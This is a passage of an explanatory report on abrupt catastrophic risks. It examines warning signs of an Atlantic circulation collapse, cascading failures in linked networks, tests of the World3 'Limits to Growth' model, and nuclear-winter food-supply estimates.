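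*Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applies a newer method to the Atlantic and puts the transition around 2064 if the current trend continues. The close match with the earlier estimate of 2065 adds little evidence, because both dates come from extending a past trend towards a threshold that nobody has observed.

Many specialists are now sceptical of the warning signs for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report on a June 2026 meeting of 61 experts. They found broad agreement that the circulation will weaken, but also that statistical warning signs are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. The experts disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened since 1850, whether North Atlantic temperatures are a reliable measure of it, and whether realistic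 warming could push it past a tipping point.

### A threshold in temperature or in speed?

The Global Tipping Points report gives a warming level instead of a date for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. It puts the likely threshold at around 2°C of warming and says that a collapse is possible below that, but that the likelihood is uncertain because suitable models and observations are few.

Newer simulations suggest that no single temperature can serve as the threshold. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide in a climate model to about four times its pre-industrial level at three speeds.

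| Yearly rise in carbon dioxide (parts per million) | What happened to the circulation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stable up to 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 | Collapse began at about 2.0°C |
| 5.0 | Collapse began at about 2.0°C |

The real rate over the past decade was 2.6 parts per million a year. The deep ocean had time to adjust along with the surface when warming was slow, but when it was fast, the surface water became lighter too quickly to sink.

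The temperatures in the table are not forecasts. Van Westen and colleagues added a large amount of fresh water to the model's North Atlantic to correct for a bias that makes its circulation too stable. With less added water, the circulation recovered in a medium-emissions scenario in which it had otherwise collapsed. The comparison between speeds is more reliable because all three runs started from the same state. If speed also matters in the real ocean, slowing the rise in emissions would reduce the risk even if the final temperature were the same. An effect of speed would also make warning signs less useful, since they work worst when a system tips because conditions change too fast.

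*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) reports simulations in which the amount of fresh water, how fast it arrived and random variation all affected whether the Atlantic overturning circulation tipped. The circulation sometimes collapsed well below the threshold for fresh water added slowly, so the probability of collapse rose over a range instead of jumping at a single limit.

Some researchers look for warning signs in the mechanism of collapse rather than in general statistics. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) tracks how much fresh water the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concludes that the circulation is heading for tipping. In an ocean simulation in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*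 (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream moved 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites have recorded a northward trend since 1993, but no such abrupt shift. These signs are harder to confuse with gaps in the data, but they depend on the model having the right mechanism.

Direct measurements are beginning to help. *Meridionally consistent decline in the observed western boundary contribution* (Xing, Elipot and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deep flow weakened over two decades at four latitudes along the western side of the Atlantic, although a stronger flow on the eastern side partly offset this. The record is still short, and *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* cites an estimate that detecting a decline would take 29 to 67 years of data from the main measuring line.

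In April 2026, a study led by Valentin Portman projected that the circulation would slow by 42% to 58% by 2100. The Independent's *Atlantic Ocean current collapse now ‘almost inevitable’* (2026) reported that this made a collapse almost certain. *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse* reports that the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, who once thought the chance of a shutdown was about 5%, now puts it at "more than 50%". But a projected slowdown is not itself evidence of a sudden change, because that depends on whether there is a threshold and where it lies. The experts at the June workshop could not agree on this.

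### Failures that spread through networks

A change can also be sudden because one failure causes others. When a power line fails, its load moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. A bank in trouble sells assets, which lowers their price and weakens other banks that hold them. A country that bans food exports to protect its own people raises the price for everyone else, and other exporters may then do the same. The price of rice roughly tripled in about six months in 2007 and 2008, mainly because of export bans and panic buying, although there was no shortage in the world harvest.

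Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. The expected total from one initial failure is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R), if R is below 1

This gives 2 failures if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. At R = 1 or more, only the size of the network limits the total. R can rise slowly for years as companies cut spare capacity or rely on the same few suppliers. Most failures will still be small during that time, so a good safety record doesn't show that the network is far from the threshold.

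Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, calculated what happens when two networks depend on each other. Their motivating case was the 2003 blackout in Italy, in which power stations and the communications network that controlled them disabled each other. In their model, every node in one network needs a working partner in the other. If each node has k random links on average and a share p of the nodes survives an initial accident, the share P that still works together afterwards is given by

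one network alone: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))

two dependent networks: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

The square appears because a node now has to stay connected in both networks. With four links per node, a single network shrinks smoothly as nodes are lost and falls apart completely only when 75% are gone. The two dependent networks fail when about 39% are gone. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops suddenly from 31% to practically zero.

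Real networks are not random, and their operators can isolate a fault or bring in reserves. If enough nodes can run without a partner, for example on backup batteries, the decline in the model becomes smooth again. The calculation therefore shows how dependence can cause a sudden failure, but not how likely one is in a real power grid. A blackout would become a global catastrophe only if it spread across many countries and outlasted stocks of fuel, food and medicine.

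Parts of the climate system can affect one another in a similar way. Global Tipping Points assessed 20 such interactions and found that most of them make tipping more likely, with the Atlantic circulation involved in 45%. These figures count the interactions but don't measure their strength, which Lohmann describes as highly uncertain.

### The case for gradual decline

Some researchers think that large systems mostly decline gradually. An amplifying feedback is not enough to cause a jump, because damping may be stronger. If the first equation had −x in place of +x, the system would have only one resting state at every level of pressure, and x would change smoothly whether a increased or decreased.

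A system's size can also make a change more gradual. If a system has a hundred parts with different thresholds, they may tip one at a time, and the whole will decline in small steps. Lohmann gives several possible examples. In simulations, the northern or southern part of Greenland's ice sheet can collapse while the other survives. Antarctica would probably lose its ice region by region, and a drying Amazon might break up into patches of forest before it disappeared. Castellana, Baars and colleagues (2019), in *Transition Probabilities of Noise-induced Transitions of the Atlantic Ocean Circulation*, found that random shocks could cause either a partial or a full collapse of the circulation, with different probabilities. This argument is weaker where the parts depend closely on one another, as in the two-network model.

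Climate models give good support to the gradual view for the Atlantic. *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (Baker, Bell and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models under extreme warming or large amounts of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds in the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and water has to sink somewhere else to replace it.

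Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026), in *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, ran one model to the year 2300 with very high emissions and rapid melting in Greenland. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened in proportion to total emissions, without a sudden drop. When they returned carbon dioxide to its 2015 level and stopped the extra meltwater, the circulation recovered within about 50 years of carbon dioxide reaching that level. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* reports that the decline can be reversed even if the melting continues.

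Critics reply that climate models tend to make the circulation too stable. Mehling and colleagues chose a model that does not seem to have the usual form of this bias, which weakens this objection to their result, but it is only one model. They also mention that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse before 2100 in the current generation of models, but lowered its confidence in that finding from high to medium. On this evidence, a large weakening this century is much better established than a sudden collapse, but nobody can rule out a collapse.

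A gradual decline can still be disastrous. In Mehling and colleagues' simulation, the circulation was so weak by 2300 that it nearly met a common definition of collapse. The main benefit of a slow decline is time to adapt, for example by planting different crops or finding new suppliers. The rice crisis eased within months, as Vietnam resumed exports and Japan offered to release some of its stocks. These measures worked because some countries had rice to spare. Adapting would be much harder if harvests failed in several major exporters at once.

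### What to ask before calling a risk abrupt

Anyone who claims that a change would be sudden should name the feedback that would drive it and give a reason to think that feedback is stronger than the damping. When the damping is stronger, a change can feed itself and still die out. In the network example, failures cause more failures even at R = 0.5, but the cascade soon ends. The same test applies to the idea that AI systems could speed up AI research. For that to produce a sudden change, each improvement would have to make the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

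A sudden change is most dangerous if it happens faster than people can notice it, agree on a response and carry it out, so assessors need to estimate how long each step would take. A delay between a cause and its visible effects adds to the danger, because the system may cross its threshold years before anyone sees damage. The delay can also lead to overshoot, in which growth continues past a sustainable level.

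Anyone who claims that a threshold exists should say which quantity has to cross it and in what units. For the Atlantic circulation, the threshold might be a temperature, an amount of fresh water or a rate of warming, and each calls for a different policy. If it is a rate, a government that monitors only the temperature could miss it. They should also say whether the change would reverse if the pressure returned to its old level, or only if it fell well below that level, as in the first equation.

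Finally, the strength of the claim depends on the data behind it. The best evidence is a jump observed in the same system, followed by jumps in similar but smaller systems, and then by jumps in several independent models. A trend in variance is weaker than any of these unless researchers have checked that it doesn't come from better instruments, filled gaps in the data or stronger shocks. A useful check is to run the same analysis on data from a system known not to tip. If the analysis still shows a tipping point, its result for the real system is not evidence of one.

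## Simulating overshoot and collapse: the World3 model and its tests

Feedbacks and thresholds usually interact. For example, if fuel became scarce, farms would produce less food, but people would also use less fuel and look for substitutes. A simulation can track many such effects at once. The best-known simulation of a global collapse is World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Researchers have been testing it for more than fifty years.

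The project began with the Club of Rome, a private group concerned about long-run global problems. In 1970 Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sketched a small world model for the group. A team led by Dennis Meadows, a former student of Forrester's, then developed it into World3. The team concluded that if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and population and industrial capacity would then most likely fall suddenly and uncontrollably. The team's book, *The Limits to Growth*, has sold ten million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012).

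### Stocks, flows and delays

World3 covers the years 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a single region. Its five sectors are population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. They contain stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, such as people or farmland, and flows that change them, such as births and deaths. The program updates every stock in the same way:

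new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

The flows depend in turn on the stocks. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which is used to build new factories. Population and capital therefore grow like savings at compound interest until shortages or pollution slow them down.

Only 12 of World3's roughly 150 equations describe stocks, and 21 describe flows. The rest carry influences from one part of the model to another, and American Scientist found most of the complexity there. The change in population follows from births and deaths by simple arithmetic, but no such rule determines how much health care lengthens life. The modellers had to choose relationships like this one, and World3 contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Life expectancy, for example, depends on food, health services, pollution and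 crowding. The modellers multiplied the four effects and kept the result between 20 and 80 years, so a complete failure of health care would reduce life expectancy to 20. If they had added the effects instead, the same failure would have removed only health care's own contribution.

Donella Meadows, the book's lead author, later co-wrote *Groping in the dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982), which lists the physical limits that the team assumed in the model. The world could farm about twice as much land as in 1970 and triple average yields. Non-renewable resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Natural processes could absorb pollution at up to 25 times the 1970 rate. The team meant these values to fall between ecological and technological views, and admitted that nobody knows the planet's true capacity.

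Growth and limits alone do not produce overshoot. A population could slow down as it approached its limit and then level off. Overshoot also requires a delay between passing the limit and responding to it. If growth continues at a steady rate during the delay, then

peak size ÷ sustainable size = e^(growth rate × delay)

With 2% growth and a 20-year delay, the peak is 49% above the sustainable level. Halving the delay cuts the excess to 22%. Some delays in World3 are physical, such as the 20 years before persistent pollution takes effect. Others are social, because people need time to notice a problem and change their habits and institutions.

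In World3, a population that overshoots its sustainable level usually falls below that level, because the excess people and factories reduce what the environment can support. They wear out farmland, use up resources and pollute the environment until it absorbs less pollution than before.

### Why doubling a resource adds so little time

Exponential growth also uses up very large stocks surprisingly quickly. Suppose a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate r. After T years, people have used (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r years' worth. Setting this equal to s gives the time until the stock runs out:

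T = ln(rs + 1) ÷ r

A 100-year supply lasts only 40 years if use grows by 4% a year, and doubling the supply adds just 15 years.

| Years the stock would last at constant use | Years it lasts at 4% growth |
|---|---|
| 100 | 40 |
| 200 | 55 |
| 250 (World3's assumption in 1970) | 60 |
| 500 | 76 |
| 2,500 | 115 |

Sixty years from 1970 is 2030, close to when decline begins in the model's best-known run. The match is only rough because resource use in World3 does not grow at a constant rate and the decline starts before resources run out.

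The formula also shows that a 100-year supply never runs out if use falls by 1% a year, because all future use adds up to exactly 100 years of use at the current rate. So the size of the stock matters less than whether use keeps growing. One critic, in Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate*, accepted that nothing can grow forever but denied that any global physical limit would stop economic growth within a period relevant to policy. Most of the later debate is about that second claim.

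### Four runs of the model

The team ran World3 many times with different assumptions. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) compares the four runs that matter most for the later tests, as they appear in the 2004 version of the model.

| Run | Added assumptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None; past patterns continue | Resource shortages cause a collapse |
| Doubled resources | Twice the initial stock of resources | Pollution causes a collapse |
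| Technology | Doubled resources, with exceptionally fast gains in efficiency, crop yields and pollution control | The cost of the technology causes a moderate decline |
| Stabilised | The same technology, with smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population levels off and welfare stays high |

In the standard run, welfare stops growing around 2020 and the collapse starts around 2030. The collapse follows from the order in which the model allocates industrial output. Resource extraction comes first, then consumption, then food and services, and new factories get whatever is left. As the best deposits run out, extraction takes a larger share. Eventually investment can't replace the factories that wear out, and industrial output falls. Farms and health services then lose the supplies they depend on, and deaths rise.

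Doubling the resources removes that constraint for a while. Industry then grows larger and pollutes more, which damages harvests and health a few decades later. The team took this as evidence that removing one limit lets growth continue only until it reaches the next. In the 1972 version, even the technology run ended in some steep falls late in the century.

The original stabilised run held population near six billion, at about the European living standard of the time. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the design of the runs makes avoiding collapse depend on coordinated global control of population, capital and pollution. The model has no countries, owners or prices, so it can't show whether policies that work through them would be as effective. However, the team's assumptions about technology were favourable. The book's runs introduced new technologies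 with no costs or delays, and Meadows and colleagues report much worse outcomes when they included costs and delays.

### The dispute over data and technology

The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's smaller model in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurements Without Data", writing that none of the model's relationships came from actual data or empirical studies. Forrester and two colleagues replied the next year in *The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974). According to Branderhorst, they had used historical data to set the model's numbers but had not fitted its equations statistically. They also objected that Nordhaus had examined equations one at a time, when their inputs all change together in the model.

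Nordhaus's charge was too strong, at least for World3, whose technical report documents its sources at length. But Meadows and colleagues concede that some of the numbers were "pure guesses". Taking a number from data is also a weaker check than testing whether the equation that uses it predicts correctly. Forrester's point about feedback is sound, but each equation still needs testing, because an error in one can spread through the whole system.

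*Models of Doom* (1973), a critique by a group at the University of Sussex, was longer than the original book. It argued, among other things, that World3 underestimated people's ability to solve problems through invention. Branderhorst answers that the group judged World3 by standards meant for linear models and ignored the runs with very optimistic assumptions about technology. The World3 team thought most of the Sussex tests were meaningless, but also that they were probably the most rigorous anyone had done. The tests had revealed features of the model that its builders had not fully understood. Meadows and colleagues recommended giving every model to "its strongest ideological enemies for testing".

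Twenty years later, Nordhaus put the objection about technology into numbers. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, built a simple growth model in which output depends on labour, capital, land, resources and technology. Without technical progress, living standards fall, because more people share the same land and resources run down. With it, they can rise indefinitely if

yearly technical progress > (land share + resource share) × population growth + resource share × yearly decline in resource use

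The shares measure how strongly output depends on each input. Nordhaus set both at 10%, population growth at 1% and the decline in resource use at 0.5%:

0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

The simulated society decays to extinction if technical progress is just below this threshold and grows richer forever if it is just above. Progress in developed countries had historically been 1% to 2% a year, well above the threshold. Nordhaus argued that doubling the resource stock doesn't test for this, because the missing element is continuing progress.

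This shows that World3's conclusion depends on an assumption about technology, but so does Nordhaus's. His formula lets labour and capital replace resources without limit, so output can grow while resource use shrinks towards zero. If every unit of output needs some minimum amount of material, general technological progress isn't enough, and people have to keep reducing that minimum. Nordhaus accepted that even perfect markets could not prevent decline in such a world, and that only evidence could settle whether we live in one. The World3 team also disputed that they had left technology out, because the model included continued progress in medicine, mining and farming for as long as the economy could pay for it.

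### How much depends on the numbers

In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh reported that changing three of World3's inputs by 10% each in 1975 was enough to avert the population collapse. The inputs they varied together included the capital needed to produce a unit of output, the share of output that people consume, and the lifetime of industrial capital. All three affect how fast industry grows:

growth of capital = share of output invested ÷ capital needed per unit of output − 1 ÷ lifetime

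In an example with invented numbers, three units of capital produce one unit of output a year, and capital lasts 15 years. People consume 40% of output, spend 25% on food, services and resources, and invest the other 35%. Capital then grows by 0.35 ÷ 3 − 1 ÷ 15, or 5% a year. If the capital needed per unit of output and the share consumed are both 10% higher, and capital's lifetime is 10% shorter, investment falls to 31% of output and growth falls to 0.31 ÷ 3.3 − 1 ÷ 13.5, or 2% a year. If resource use grows with capital, a stock that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use lasts 90 years at 2% growth, compared with 52 years at 5%. Small changes have this large an effect because growth is the difference between two larger numbers, the rates of investment and depreciation.

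Branderhorst reports that Graham Turner, a defender of the model, later repeated such runs and still found overshoot and collapse. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as averting a collapse. Unless they first agree on a threshold, one side could count a later or gentler fall as a collapse averted while the other does not.

Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) reported a much larger test in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*. They gave each input a range based on the data behind it and ran the model a million times with randomly chosen values. Where an input rested on intuition or a single source, they assigned it a standard deviation of 15% to 20%.

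The simulated population in 2030 varied by 1.5 billion people across the middle half of the runs and by 3.76 billion across the middle 90%. Pollution was even more uncertain. But over 95% of the runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline. A few avoided any sudden fall, but Heath and colleagues considered these unlikely.

Three changes of 10% can avert the collapse, yet almost all of a million random runs include one. This is partly because random runs rarely make all three helpful changes together. If each of the three inputs has a standard deviation of 10%, each has a 16% chance of moving at least 10% in the helpful direction, and all three do so in only 0.4% of runs. Heath and colleagues assumed that the inputs vary independently, but one policy or economic trend could shift all three, so the share of runs that end in collapse is not the probability that the world will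 collapse.

The million runs also share the same equations. World3 has no renewable resources, and Heath and colleagues point out that this omission alone nearly guarantees a collapse. If an economy depends on a stock that can only shrink, varying the size of the stock or how fast people use it mostly changes the date of the collapse. Varying the inputs therefore cannot reveal this error in the model.

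### Which run does the world follow?

Another way to test World3 is to compare its runs with what has happened since 1972. Turner found in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) that the world was closely following the standard run. Branderhorst, who published a version of the work in 2021 under the name Herrington, repeated the comparison with data available in 2019 and got a different result. The table shows the number of measures, such as population or food per person, for which each run was closest to the data. Ties count for every run involved.

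| Model and check | Standard | Doubled resources | Technology | Stabilised | No good match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 model, checked in 2014 | 6 | Not tested | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1972 model, data to 2019 | 3 | Not tested | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2004 model, data to 2019 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of runs and model version, since Turner did not test the doubled-resources run. But even when Branderhorst used the same 1972 model as Turner, the standard run was no longer clearly the best fit. The main difficulty is that the runs hardly differ before 2020, so a few more years of data or a different scoring method can change which run fits best. Branderhorst acknowledges this and treats the result as preliminary.

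The earlier arithmetic shows why a good match during growth is weak evidence of what follows. If use grows by 4% a year, a world with a 100-year supply and a world with a 200-year supply use exactly the same amount for 40 years, and then the first runs out. Nobody could tell the two worlds apart from their records of use over those 40 years. Heath and colleagues add that a plain exponential curve would also have matched population and industrial output well. The World3 team themselves were "not much impressed" by the model's ability to match history, because such a match is easy to achieve.

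The model does worse at predicting turning points, which would be a more informative test. In all four runs that Branderhorst tested, death rates were already rising, but the real rate was not. Real food per person was also higher than in any of the runs. In an updated standard run from 1992, as Nordhaus describes it, food production per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40% over the next three decades, while industrial production per person peaked around 2010. Branderhorst's figures for food supply, which run to 2013, show no such decline.

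The team had warned that its runs were not predictions, so a missed date doesn't refute its general argument, but it limits how much a good fit supports the model. If modellers recalibrate after each miss and move the peak into the future, the model can stay close to the data indefinitely without passing a test of its main claim.

Results also depend on what researchers choose to measure. World3 uses a single quantity, "pollution", to represent everything from pesticides to nuclear waste. Branderhorst tried two proxies for it and found that plastic production matched the runs moderately well, while carbon dioxide did not. For industrial output, researchers have used total economic production, an index of industrial production, or investment in buildings and equipment. Each choice is defensible, but the freedom to choose makes a match weaker evidence for the model.

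### The 2023 recalibration

The most thorough attempt to update the model is *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), by Nebel, Kling and colleagues. They selected 35 inputs and used a program to search for values that brought the 2004 model closer to eight data series. The program tried a range of values for one input, kept the best, moved on to the next and repeated the process until the improvement levelled off.

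For each series, they divided the typical gap between model and data by the average of the data. They then combined the eight errors, giving more weight to the series they trusted most. The total fell by 18%, from 0.3318 in the standard run to 0.2719. The individual results are more mixed:

| Series | Error in the standard run | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
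| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per person | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Non-renewable resources | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per person | 0.929 | 0.619 |
| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 |

The fit worsened for three of the eight series (food, resources and human welfare), and the error for welfare doubled. Most of the improvement came from industrial output, pollution and services. For food and several other series, Nebel and colleagues compared yearly percentage changes because the model and the data use different units. An error above 1 for food therefore means the model typically missed the yearly change by more than the average change.

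Some of the new input values are hard to believe. The fraction of people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to 1.02, although it can't exceed 1. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry fell from ten years to about six months. The delay before pollution takes effect grew from 20 years to more than 110. A search that only minimises error doesn't rule out such values, because it includes no physical limits.

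The largest change raised the average lifetime of industrial capital from 2 years to about 15. Only the longer lifetime is plausible for factories and machines. With a two-year lifetime, half of all capital would wear out every year, and industry in the example above would shrink by 38% a year instead of growing. The standard run shows a century of growth, so the listed starting value may be a mistake. If so, the biggest change in the recalibration would be weak evidence of how the world has changed since 1972.

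The result also depends on where the search begins. When Nebel and colleagues started with the standard stock of resources, the program settled slightly below it. When they started with twice as much, it settled between the two. The main version ended 30% above the standard stock. Resource depletion causes the collapse in the recalibrated model, so the size of the stock does most to determine the timing, and the data have not established that size. Every version they tried still showed overshoot and collapse, but all of the versions shared World3's structure.

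They also fitted the model to all the recent data they had, leaving no later years to test it on. A stronger test would be, for example, to fit the inputs to data up to 2000 and compare the model's predictions with data from the next two decades. With 35 adjustable inputs, a better fit to known data is not surprising.

Nebel and colleagues place the collapse between 2024 and 2030. In their graph, industrial output had already peaked by the time they wrote, but the data they used showed only slower growth. Similarly, Heath and colleagues found in earlier data that economic output per person had begun to exceed the standard run by about 2016.

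The predicted period has begun, so new figures on industrial production can now count for or against the claim. To confirm it, industrial output per person would have to fall and stay down, not just grow more slowly. The drops in 2008 and 2020 were temporary, caused by a financial crisis and a pandemic, and World3 isn't designed to reproduce them. Even at the predicted time, a long slump that started with a trade war would fit the theory only if scarce resources kept output from recovering. If industrial output per person is still rising after 2030, this version of the model will have failed, even if a later collapse remains possible.

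### Testing the cause as well as the curve

Because many models can produce the same curve, checking the steps that are supposed to lead to the collapse is more useful than checking the curve itself. In the standard run, resource extraction should take a growing share of the world's capital well before total output falls. Researchers can measure that share, or related quantities, without waiting for a disaster.

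The evidence is mixed. If the best deposits were running out faster than technology improved, miners should produce less per hour of work. Nordhaus found the opposite in most of the US industries he examined. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour grew by 6.0% a year in copper mining, 4.3% in iron and 3.4% in coal, compared with 0.7% in business outside farming. In oil and gas, however, it fell by 3.5% a year. Nebel and colleagues also cite work by Turner showing that oil producers get less and less energy back for each unit they use in extraction. So depletion may outpace technology for some resources but not others. World3 can't represent this difference because it combines all the resources in a single stock.

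Researchers can also change the model's structure and see whether it still produces a collapse. According to Heath and colleagues, a 2012 energy model that included renewable sources still showed total energy production falling sharply after 2060. This supports the standard run more than another thousand variations of World3 would, because World3 omits renewables, which nearly guarantees a collapse. Earth4All, a newer model built for the book's fiftieth anniversary, includes world regions and social inequality. Its pessimistic scenario shows rising social tension and falling well-being, but the work no longer focuses on sharp declines in the main quantities. Early comparisons with other models were also mixed. Meadows and colleagues say that one other global model reached very similar conclusions by a different method, while models built with other techniques did not, though those were also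 designed to answer different questions.

World3's builders usually claimed only that a system with fast growth, limits and long delays tends to overshoot. They did not claim to know when it would do so or how far it would fall. This claim is easier to defend than a forecast, and it is useful because it suggests that shortening delays is as important as finding more resources. But it is compatible with almost any date for the peak, and it gives no probability of collapse.

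Problems arise when people treat a model's pattern as a forecast. Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, warn against taking a model developed and tested for one purpose and using it for another. They add that a model whose parts don't correspond to anything measurable works like an analogy, which can suggest ideas but can't supply reliable forecasts or explanations. In the 1970s, Forrester told a committee of the US Congress that cutting investment in industry and food production would help to slow population growth. Such a policy could do great harm if the model were wrong, so it would need much better evidence than a recurring pattern in the model's output. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated the model's fitness as a policy tool.

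The model is least reliable after the peak. Nebel and colleagues say that the relationships between its variables are valid only for the "rising edge" of the curves, because World3 keeps them fixed, while people would reorganise their economies and institutions during a collapse. Four decades earlier, World3's builders had likewise said they knew too little to represent the response to a complete reversal of past trends. The steep falls in the graphs are therefore poor evidence of how many people would die, and they can't show whether the survivors would rebuild.

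## Judging whether humanity could recover

Before analysts can judge whether the survivors of a collapse would rebuild, they need to say what failing to recover would mean, because people call damage "irreversible" in three senses:

- Nobody could undo it, whatever they did. Human extinction is the plainest case.
- People or nature could undo it, but only over centuries or longer. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* reports that 1.5 to 2°C of warming is likely to set off the long-term collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. The ice could grow back, but because of hysteresis the climate might first have to become colder than it was when the melting began.
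- People could undo it but never do, because a new order keeps itself in place. A world dictatorship that nobody managed to overthrow would be an example.

To assess a particular catastrophe, analysts estimate how many people would survive and where, what they could eat, and what knowledge and equipment they would still have. They also consider which resources earlier generations have used up, and what other disasters might strike before the survivors had rebuilt. Nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow a nuclear war, is a good example because researchers have modelled survival and food supply in detail.

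### Nuclear winter: from fires to famine

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food would remain after six possible wars. In each war, a week of bombing starts fires in cities that send soot into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight heats the soot, and it rises above the rain that would wash it out. It then spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years.

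With 150 million tonnes of soot, the temperature over cropland would fall by up to 14.8°C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C cooler in the last ice age. Production of the main crops would fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Even 5 million tonnes of soot would cut production by 7%, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. The table shows five of the six wars.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
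|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The widely quoted figure of five billion deaths from a war between the United States and Russia comes from the last column. The estimate assumes that countries stop trading food, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. It also assumes that each country feeds as many people as it can and the rest get nothing.

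In the 47-million-tonne case, the team found that there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. The same climate could therefore leave 2.5 billion people without food or nobody, depending on how people responded. Equal sharing seems unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when food was plentiful. But the result shows that estimating a death toll of this kind partly depends on predicting political decisions.

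The team also left out things that would help, such as hardier crops, greenhouses, and foods that need little light, and things that would hurt, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The count stops after two years, when harvests in the worst case are still falling.

### Would the soot get high enough?

The climate effects of a nuclear war depend on how much soot from its fires reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' studies of such a conflict. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, found that it would cause a global nuclear winter, but Reisner and colleagues, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found that it would not. The groups made different assumptions about the soot and the kind of fire. A firestorm, which forms when many fires merge,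 can lift smoke much higher than a fire that wind drives along the ground, because it creates a powerful column of hot air.

Critics said that the Los Alamos simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, ran for too short a time, and ignored the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos group answered that it had now tried a range of fuel loads and that its winds were below the threshold for a firestorm, but it accepted that the heat from clouds needed more attention. The missing cloud heat is the most damaging criticism, because in later simulations that included moisture, firestorm smoke rose much higher, and ordinary humidity was enough to carry soot into the stratosphere.

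If the Los Alamos result held for a war with 4,400 nuclear weapons, less than a million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere and the Earth would cool by about 0.2°C, too little to threaten the world's food.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have divided along institutional lines since the 1980s. Most researchers at universities and civilian agencies expect severe cooling, while most at the laboratories that design US weapons doubt it. The prospect of severe cooling gives a country less reason to attack first, because it could starve itself by doing so. Ross considers neither side politically neutral. The two sides' interests may explain why the dispute has lasted, but they don't show who is right. Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 heated up in the sun, rose into the stratosphere and stayed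 there for months, which supports the claim that soot can lift itself. But these fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot and show little about how a modern city would burn.

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the whole chain of effects without running any models. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions and in how societies would respond. Its largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the Rutgers team's worst case, partly because the committee thinks a country would probably use only about half its arsenal. Using fewer warheads might not reduce cooling proportionally, because extra smoke makes less difference once the sky is already dark. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

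### From billions dead to nobody left

The Rutgers team used 2010 populations, which totaled 6.7 billion in the countries it covered. If the worst estimate is right, about 1.4 billion of those people would still have food after two years. Most of them would live far from the northern countries that did the fighting. Food supplies would fall by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China, but by 65% in India. Australia would do much better because its wheat would survive, but it would probably have to cope with large numbers of refugees.

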